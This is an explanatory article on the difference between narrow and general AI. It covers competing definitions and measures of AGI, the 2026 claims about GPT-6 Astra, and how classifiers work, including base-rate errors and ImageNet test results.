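# Narrow and general AI: categorisation, recommendation, planning and adaptation, and how far regulation should look ahead

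## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and how learned systems work

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks on which people use their minds, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or choosing a move in chess. Researchers have long pursued two kinds. Narrow AI is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. In September 2021, AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a Stanford University review of the field, still counted every leading application as narrow.

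Policy makers adopted this distinction and often assumed that general AI was far off. A 2016 White House report concluded that concern about general AI should have little effect on current policy. Since then, language models have become able to do so many different things that the labels "narrow" and "general" no longer classify systems well. In early 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI". Fridman had defined AGI as AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that few AI researchers accept that definition, though they do not agree on a better one.

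### Four distinctions

"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks a system can handle. People often use three other pairs of words in their place, but those pairs describe different properties.

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is newer than the field of AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that "AGI" caught on among researchers frustrated with the AI research of the late 1990s and early 2000s. They felt that their colleagues were training computers for single tasks such as games, a famous example being the chess system Deep Blue, and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article, but it spread independently of him. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*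 that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin wanted a book title less controversial than "Real AI", and the researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

The opposite term is "narrow" AI, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined in a Forbes essay as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks" (quoted in Treder, *Advanced Human Intelligence*, 2005). His examples included diagnosing heart disease and landing aeroplanes. By this definition, a narrow system may well be better than any person at its task. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Germany, who worked in AI research at the time, nonetheless found the new vocabulary insulting. She thought the term "AGI" divided researchers into those with a serious aim and everybody else, although some of the supposedly lesser projects, such as game playing, later helped the whole field advance.

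The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" come from philosophy. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who reads only English sits alone and follows an English rulebook for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. Chinese readers outside come to take his replies for a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what any of the characters mean. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and still not understand Chinese.

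Both sides accept that the replies are good. Searle's argument does not rule out a machine that can do every cognitive task a person can but has no mind, so it does not limit the range of tasks a machine could do. Kurzweil confused matters by using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI, so readers who find the phrase in an older text have to work out which meaning the writer intended.

"Specialised" and "general-purpose" describe how people can use a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specific function. This definition is fairly easy to meet, so a model can be general-purpose and still be far from general AI. Although AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, cannot write a letter, it qualifies because biologists can adapt such models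 to several jobs, such as designing new peptides.

A tool returns an output and leaves any action to a person, whereas an agent takes a series of actions towards a goal. (Searle also described computers as tools, but he meant instruments for psychologists.) Whether a system is a tool or an agent does not determine how wide a range of tasks it can handle. A Go program makes a series of moves to win but can only play Go, while a chatbot can answer questions on almost any subject without acting on the answers.

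### Learning from examples

Early AI systems mostly followed rules written by people. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave tax-preparation software as a good example in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2019), and added that the cost and labour of writing rules by hand limit where they can be used. Machine learning replaces the rules with numbers that a training procedure sets from examples.

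Suppose a bank wants to flag fraudulent log-ins. It has records of 10,000 past log-ins, and its staff have marked each one as fraudulent or genuine. The bank puts 8,000 of them into a training set and locks the other 2,000 away as a test set. To keep the arithmetic small, let each record hold two facts: whether the device was new (x₁, which is 1 or 0) and how many wrong passwords came first (x₂). The system computes

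z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and p, which always lies between 0 and 1, serves as the estimated probability of fraud. The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the parameters. Nobody at the bank chooses their values.

Training needs an objective, which is a quantity to raise or lower. A common choice is to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the system was confident and right, and large when it was confident and wrong. If all the parameters start at zero, p is 0.5 for every log-in. Suppose the first training record is a fraud, from a new device after three wrong passwords. The loss on it is 0.69. Training then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, each parameter changes by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) × its input (b counts as having an input of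 1), which gives w₁ = 0.05, w₂ = 0.15 and b = 0.05. For the same record, z is now 0.55, p has risen to 0.63 and the loss has dropped to 0.46. Training on a genuine log-in lowers p instead. After many passes through the 8,000 records, the parameters nearly stop changing.

A low loss on the training set proves little, since a lookup table that stored the 8,000 answers would have zero loss. So the bank tests the finished system on the 2,000 records not used in training. If it does nearly as well on those, it has generalised, meaning that its parameters capture something about fraud and not just about the log-ins in the training set. Even then, a good score is weak evidence about next year's fraudsters, because the test records come from the same period and the same customers as the training records. The loss is also only a stand-in for the bank's actual goal, which is to lose less money without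 locking out its customers.

Systems that recognise images work in the same way on a larger scale. Defense Media Network describes a network trained on labelled photographs of dogs, cats and rabbits. The training procedure makes small adjustments after each photograph until the network identifies the animals correctly, and the trained network then recognises pets in photographs it has never processed. Such networks have layers, of which the first may pick out edges and simple shapes and the deeper ones combine these into faces or whole objects. The same adjustment of parameters, usually called weights in neural networks, produces these features without engineers programming them.

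The trained fraud detector is narrow because it can only produce one number about log-ins, but the method that produced it can be used for almost any task that has labelled examples. AI100 draws the same contrast for AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five in 2016. AlphaGo could only play Go, but the methods used to build it were general. It combined learning from examples with a search through possible lines of play and with reinforcement learning, in which the procedure adjusts a system according to a reward, here winning or losing.

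### From predicting text to taking actions

Training a language model starts with the same method as the bank's model, but the task is to predict the next piece of text. Nobody has to label the examples, because the right answer is whatever comes next in the text. AI100 gives the example of the unfinished sentence "I really enjoyed reading your...", where "book" or "article" is a likelier continuation than "coffee" or "bicycle". The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, but the possible answers are now all the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary instead of two labels. To write, the model picks a continuation based on its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

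The breadth of these models comes from their training data. Predicting the next word across a large part of the internet is easier with some knowledge of grammar, geography, arithmetic and the conventions of computer programs, so training favours parameter settings that capture such regularities. Most leading models use a design known as the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism weights earlier parts of the text by their relevance to the current prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then train the model further on selected examples and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text.

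The next stage is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, where a program can check success, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing code that must pass certain tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, with intermediate steps, and the program checks each result. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct results. Repeating this over many problems produces a reasoning model, which writes out steps before it answers.

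The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle adapted from real outputs. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and compared them before settling on the coffee bean, though its remarks about pencils and candles barely make sense. The gain was considerable on harder problems. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score. Progress has been clearest in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where people or programs can check the steps.

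The model described so far only produces text. A harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools, turns it into an agent. Many writers prefer the word "scaffolding", as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the harness stops it. The model's parameters need not change during this process, and the same model can answer questions in a chat window or repair software. A test of an agent therefore always measures the model and its harness together.

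### Why the old division became awkward

The bank could now use a general-purpose model instead of training a detector on its 8,000 labelled records. The model could judge whether a log-in record looks fraudulent, suggest which security setting to recommend to the customer, draft the warning letter, and plan an investigation and carry it out through a harness. The purpose-built detector may still be cheaper and more accurate at its one job. A system that does all of these tasks is hardly narrow in Kurzweil's sense, but it may not be general by anyone's definition.

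Experts describe such capabilities as "jagged", excellent on some hard tasks and poor on some easy ones. Using evidence published before December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including completing projects of several days independently, doing useful household work with robots, and solving problems that need novel insight. The list covers only the models of late 2025. The meaning of "general" has also changed. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* criticises people for making the standard harder whenever a machine meets it. Mitchell, however, notes that common definitions of AGI became less demanding after robots kept failing at simple handling of objects. They dropped the physical world and kept only what a person can do at a computer.

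The dispute over labels rests on a more definite claim about what machines can and cannot do by learning from examples. DARPA made this claim by dividing AI into three waves. In the first, engineers wrote the rules, and the systems could reason about tightly defined problems but could not learn. The second was statistical learning, which *Three Waves of AI* (2017), a summary of a talk by DARPA's John Launchbury, describes as good at classification and prediction but with "minimal abstraction or reasoning abilities". *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides by Prabhakar from her time as the agency's director, lists perceiving and learning separately from reasoning "to plan and to decide", and names contextual adaptation as the third wave, still to come. DARPA's doubts about reasoning concerned the systems that learn, since rule-based programs could already reason in their small domains.

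In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) drew a similar distinction between recognising patterns and building models of the world, and between predicting and explaining. The journal version calls human thought "fundamentally a model building activity". Language models are hard to place in this contrast. They are first trained purely to predict, then rewarded for whatever steps reach a correct result, and neither objective rules out their parameters coming to hold something like a model of the world. It is hard to tell from the training method whether they do, but easier to test what the finished systems can do. Such tests provide evidence for assessing the claim that recognising patterns, however well a machine does it, is different from planning towards a goal and adapting to a situation outside its training.

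## How generality is defined and measured

Whether test results show a gap between present systems and general AI depends on the definition of general AI, and the main definitions differ more than their wording suggests. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the best-known definitions measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one. A system may therefore meet one definition and be far from meeting another.

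### Reward and learning

The most abstract definition comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they proposed to imagine an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, from guessing coin tosses to chess and far beyond, and to add up how well it does:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all computable environments, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) is smaller for more complicated environments, so an environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit program about one in a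 million. The sum Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

A chess program collects little reward outside a handful of environments, so its total is low. On this definition, the gap is the reward an agent fails to collect. The formula doesn't refer to people, so no value of Υ marks the arrival of general AI unless somebody first works out the value for a person. Nobody can do that exactly, because no program can find K for every environment, and K also depends on the programming language one picks. Researchers have designed practical substitutes. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, lists one by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that generates interactive environments automatically and records how well an agent adapts to them.

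François Chollet, the software engineer behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring skill at all. With enough training data or enough hand-written knowledge, developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. For one task and one required level of skill, the core of his formula is

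efficiency = difficulty of generalisation / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system had at the start, including anything its builders put in. Experience is the data or practice it then received. The difficulty of generalisation is high when the task goes far beyond both. Suppose two programs start with the same priors and reach the same strength at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first is much more intelligent in Chollet's sense. He defined these quantities in terms of program length, which makes the exact formula as hard to calculate as Legg and Hutter's. His puzzles approximate it by presenting unfamiliar tasks with very little to learn from.

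### Levels of performance and economic value

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems separately on breadth and performance. A system is either narrow or general, and a general system can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rates performance by comparison with people.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
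|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | At or slightly above an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2 Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4 Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI", level 2 in the general column, came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, so the gap here is between levels 1 and 2.

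Separating the scales also allows a much earlier date for general AI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that AGI arrived with the first large language models. They wrote poorly but were general, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Agüera y Arcas thinks a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity, because predicting text requires so much knowledge. Musser points out that this doesn't hold for people, since patients who lose language after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks breadth is not enough and that a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person does and learn better from it, a requirement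 very close to Chollet's.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, the gap between current AI and AGI is the work that people still do better. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether manual work counts, so two economists studying the same labour market could disagree about whether AGI has been reached. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered a simpler test, $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

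### A score from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results by looking for abilities that vary together across people. Most major individual IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten components, leaving out physical skills, and weight each at 10%, so a score of 100% means AGI.

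| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The 30-point rise in about two years came mostly from reasoning, mathematics, hearing, and reading and writing. GPT-5's profile is still "jagged", with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The memory tests cover tasks most office workers do without thinking, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week.

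Developers work around the missing memory by putting whole documents or codebases into the model's input each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make a system look more general than it is. Long inputs are expensive to process and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Search tools hide another weakness, in how models retrieve stored knowledge. GPT-5 earned four of the six points for retrieving it fluently but none of the four for avoiding made-up facts.

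Planning and adaptation, which DARPA had thought beyond systems that only learn statistically, are worth one point each out of a hundred. They are two of the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 earned the planning point. The sample planning problem is to arrange a 14-day trip through three European cities with limited flights and a friend to meet in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. GPT-5 did not earn the adaptation point, which is tested with the Wisconsin Card Sorting task. In that task, the subject must work out an unstated rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". Someone who believes that planning and adaptation are most of what separates people from machines will find this weighting odd, since a system could fail at both and still score 98%. The other components test related abilities, especially memory, but the total score is a poor guide to whether a system can plan and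 adapt.

The percentage score is also less fixed than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but provide no standard set of questions, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. Their examples are in English and fit some cultures better than others.

### What a total hides

Adding up the component scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and a zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

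A geometric mean, here the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, penalises weaknesses much more than an ordinary average does. If each component runs from 0 to 100, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their ordinary average is 57. Because one score is zero, the geometric mean is zero, the same as GPT-4's, and so reflects none of the progress between the two models.

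Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a middle way. For component scores s₁ to s₁₀, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p = 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which uneven scores lower even further. If all of a system's scores were equal, M would be the same for every p. Fourati averages M over values of p from −1 to 1 to get a "coherence" measure, on which GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati starts from an ordinary average of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table.)

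The idea behind the measure is sensible, since a person who cannot form memories cannot make up for it by being good at algebra. But the numbers depend heavily on choices that have little to do with the system. Fourati's formula cannot handle a zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number, which makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16 instead of 0. A replacement a thousand times smaller would halve that score. How the abilities are divided matters even more. According to *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025), the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single broad ability. Merging the two components accordingly gives GPT-5 a score of 20 out of 100 on the combined component and raises its geometric mean from 0 to about 54. Splitting components has the opposite effect. When Fourati takes geometric means inside each component, GPT-5's 60 for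 auditory processing drops to nearly nothing, because it failed some of the small subtests.

To support the coherence scores, Fourati notes that they resemble results on two hard reasoning benchmarks. On one of these, ARC-AGI-2, versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18%. Two resemblances are weak evidence, because there are dozens of benchmarks to choose from.

Reynolds objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing lacks something essential, yet each failure lowers the score by the same ten points. He suggests basing the weights partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, such as 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. But his illustrative weights work against his own example, because they reduce memory storage from 10% to 7% and raise GPT-5's total to about 64%. Correlations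 among people may be the wrong basis for weighting memory. Hardly anyone who takes an intelligence test has no long-term memory, so the data cannot show how much a mind depends on having one.

He also objects that a single test session cannot show whether an ability is lasting or temporary, and this objection is harder to answer. He proposes retesting after a delay and under changed conditions, and measuring separately whether a system retains what someone taught it and whether it corrects its own mistakes.

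### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a framework of ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (which include planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report what share of those people the system beats on each faculty, without combining the results into a single score.

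The gap is a list of how far a system is from the human median on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, however good it is at the others. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half the sample on each. This comparison group is easier to match than the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, since their 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every component.

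So far the framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and do not score any real ones. They also judge existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so developers may have trained their models on the answers.

### A list of tasks

One can also skip the theory and name things a general AI should be able to do. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet on ten tasks. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. The tasks are:

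- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write engaging obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
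- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check

Marcus and Brundage agreed that AI succeeding at eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of generality. A panel of judges will decide the result. If AI reaches eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage will give $20,000.

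### Three hard cases

Three unusual systems help show what each definition measures. The philosopher Ned Block described the first in 1981, a giant lookup table that stores a good reply to every possible conversation up to some length. Nobody could build it, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, inputs of just 100 fragments would need about 10^470 entries, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. The second, also hypothetical, is a bundle of narrow systems behind one interface, where a small program passes chess questions to a chess engine, French to a translator and so on. The third is a real system, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

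| Definition | Lookup table | Bundle of narrow systems | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Very high | Low outside its specialities | Impossible to calculate |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Near zero | Low | Partial evidence only |
| *Levels of AGI* | General | General only if it can learn new skills | Needs comparison with skilled adults on many tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | AGI if it does most work better | AGI if it does most work better | Needs evidence from actual work |
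| Psychometric score | Up to 100% | High if it covers all ten components | Needs the full set of tests |
| DeepMind profile | Passes | Passes if it covers all ten faculties | Needs tests that were still missing in March 2026 |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Fails on cost | Fails if the systems are wholly separate | For the judges to decide |

The lookup table passes every test of performance because its replies are right. Chollet's definition excludes it because every answer was there at the start and the table never generalises. Burnell and colleagues say that they judge what a system can do, not how it does it, and by that standard the table should qualify. But they add, in describing reasoning, that automatic pattern matching would not typically count, which is a criterion about how a system works. The same problem arises in practice when a model has memorised the answers to a particular test.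 To catch this, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions, and Burnell and colleagues want private questions.

The bundle is closer to how companies now build products, in which a language model calls on search engines, calculators and other models. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, partly because developers often do not disclose where the model ends and the tools begin, and partly because the human brain also has specialised modules. They acknowledge that a model then becomes "more intelligent" when someone gives it a calculator. Marcus and Brundage instead forbid ten completely separate systems, but allow some tailoring to each task within a budget of roughly $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", so a large enough collection of specialists could satisfy it even if none of them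 were general.

### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Astra's release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived". As AGI Society points out, neither man named a definition or a test. Huang had accepted one in March, when he and Lex Fridman discussed an AI that could build a billion-dollar company. No such company had appeared by September, and Fortune (2026) found no mention of that criterion in his new post.

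Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra* cites two executives who put AGI further off than Huang did, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The evidence for Astra's generality is impressive but uneven. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these benchmarks tests whether Astra remembers what someone taught it a week earlier, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which counts in its favour under Chollet's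 definition. But his formula also gives a system less credit the more it relies on priors and earlier training, which the number of actions doesn't measure. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet (The Next Web, 2026).

Within days OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society rightly objects to crediting Astra with the work of several systems. Doing so would again treat a bundle of systems as one, and these systems did not even share an interface.

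Better scores would not persuade some critics. Before Astra's release, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who claim AGI has arrived mistake performance on individual, often well-known tasks for intelligence as a whole. That warning is fair for a short list of benchmarks but less convincing for a broad set of new and private tasks, because tests can only measure some kind of performance. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. If the standard is a well-educated adult, Goertzel's first point nearly concedes that Astra meets it.

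Aguilera Briones had already tested a simplified version of the claim that AGI has arrived, which held that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. The psychometric, skill-acquisition and level-based definitions did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. This was one author's scoring of evidence from 2024 and 2025, so it does not settle whether Astra is AGI, but the definitions would probably still give different results.

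Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped to write the psychometric definition but in September appealed to the bet's ten tasks, several of which Forrester thinks look more like superintelligence. The bet came ten months before the definition, which weakens that charge. Forrester's complaint about the tasks' difficulty is stronger. According to the bet's description, four tasks require ordinary adult ability, two require expert ability and four require ability at the limits of the most proficient people. A system that managed all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need two of the four exceptional ones to pass. It could therefore fail the test even if it could write sound legal briefs and large, bug-free programs from a plain description.

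## Categorisation: assigning inputs to known classes

Even sceptics such as DARPA accept that learning systems are good at categorisation, which engineers call classification. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a log-in record, to one of several classes that its builders fixed in advance.

### From an image to a decision

Suppose the list is cat, dog and rabbit. A photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The layers combine these numbers, and the last layer produces one score per class. Scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the scores z₁ to z_K, for K classes, into probabilities:

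p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

If the scores are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 67%, 24% and 9%. With only two classes, the formula reduces to the one in the bank's fraud detector, where z is the difference between the two scores.

Someone still has to decide how to act on a probability such as 67%. For photographs, the usual rule is to pick the most probable class. For a disease, a hospital would normally choose a threshold and flag every patient whose probability is above it. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a sick patient compared with flagging a healthy one, which cannot be learned from the training data.

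The method assumes that the list of classes is complete. Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, so a classifier whose only classes are cat, dog and rabbit will divide that 100% among them even when the photograph shows a teapot, and may give one of them a very high probability.

It also assumes that the inputs in use resemble those in training. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) state this formally in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* A test set drawn from a distribution D only estimates the error on future inputs from D. If the inputs in use come from a different distribution D′ (distribution shift), the estimate guarantees nothing. An ordinary classifier does not adapt to the change either, because its parameters normally stay fixed after training.

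### Rare conditions and false alarms

A classifier can meet both assumptions and still mislead the people who use it. Take a medical test with 95% sensitivity (it flags 95% of people who have the condition) and 95% specificity (it clears 95% of people who don't). Suppose 1% of people have the condition. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have it, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 495. So 590 people get an alarm, and only 95 of them, or 16%, are ill. In general,

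share of correct alarms = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

where the base rate is the share of the people tested who have the condition. If the base rate were 34%, 91% of the same test's alarms would be correct.

Part of the error therefore lies in how people use the output. A doctor who tells all 590 people that they are ill will be wrong 495 times. A doctor who sends them for a second test has narrowed 10,000 people down to 590 and missed only five patients. If the second test is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, 78% of the people flagged by both are ill. Running the same model on the same X-ray again would not help, because it would repeat its mistakes. (Legal rules on biometric categorisation and other high-risk purposes often attach to the use for a similar reason.)

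Real screening can be much worse than this example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% of which showed pneumonia. When they set the threshold to reach 95% sensitivity on new NIH X-rays, only 1.5% of the X-rays the network flagged showed pneumonia, hardly better than picking at random. Both the low base rate and the low specificity, just 25%, contributed to this result. With 95% specificity, about 19% of the flagged X-rays would have shown pneumonia.

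### What the ImageNet scores measured

The best-known test of classifiers is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the internet. Its yearly competition asked systems to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the system's five best guesses. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the lowest error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people on the same measure.

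The council also cautioned that, for many image classifiers, someone can create a picture that looks like random noise to a person but that the classifier confidently labels as a specific object. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input built to make a model fail. Training adjusts a model's parameters to suit the images, but one way to build an adversarial example is to hold the parameters fixed and adjust the pixels, step by step, until the score for "cat" is high. Softmax then gives "cat" a probability near 1, because it compares "cat" only with the other classes on the list. Attackers can also start from a real photograph and make changes too small for a person to notice.

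Accuracy can drop without any attacker. Recht and colleagues built a new set of 10,000 test images by repeating the process used for ImageNet's original test set. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Models were roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. The first guess of the best model of the time was correct for 72% of them, compared with 83% of the originals.

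Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new test because its images were slightly harder, and showed that they could recover the old scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. Chance could account for only a point or two. If almost a decade of tuning models on the old test images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. ImageNet scores were thus reliable for comparing classifiers but not for predicting how often they would be right on other images.

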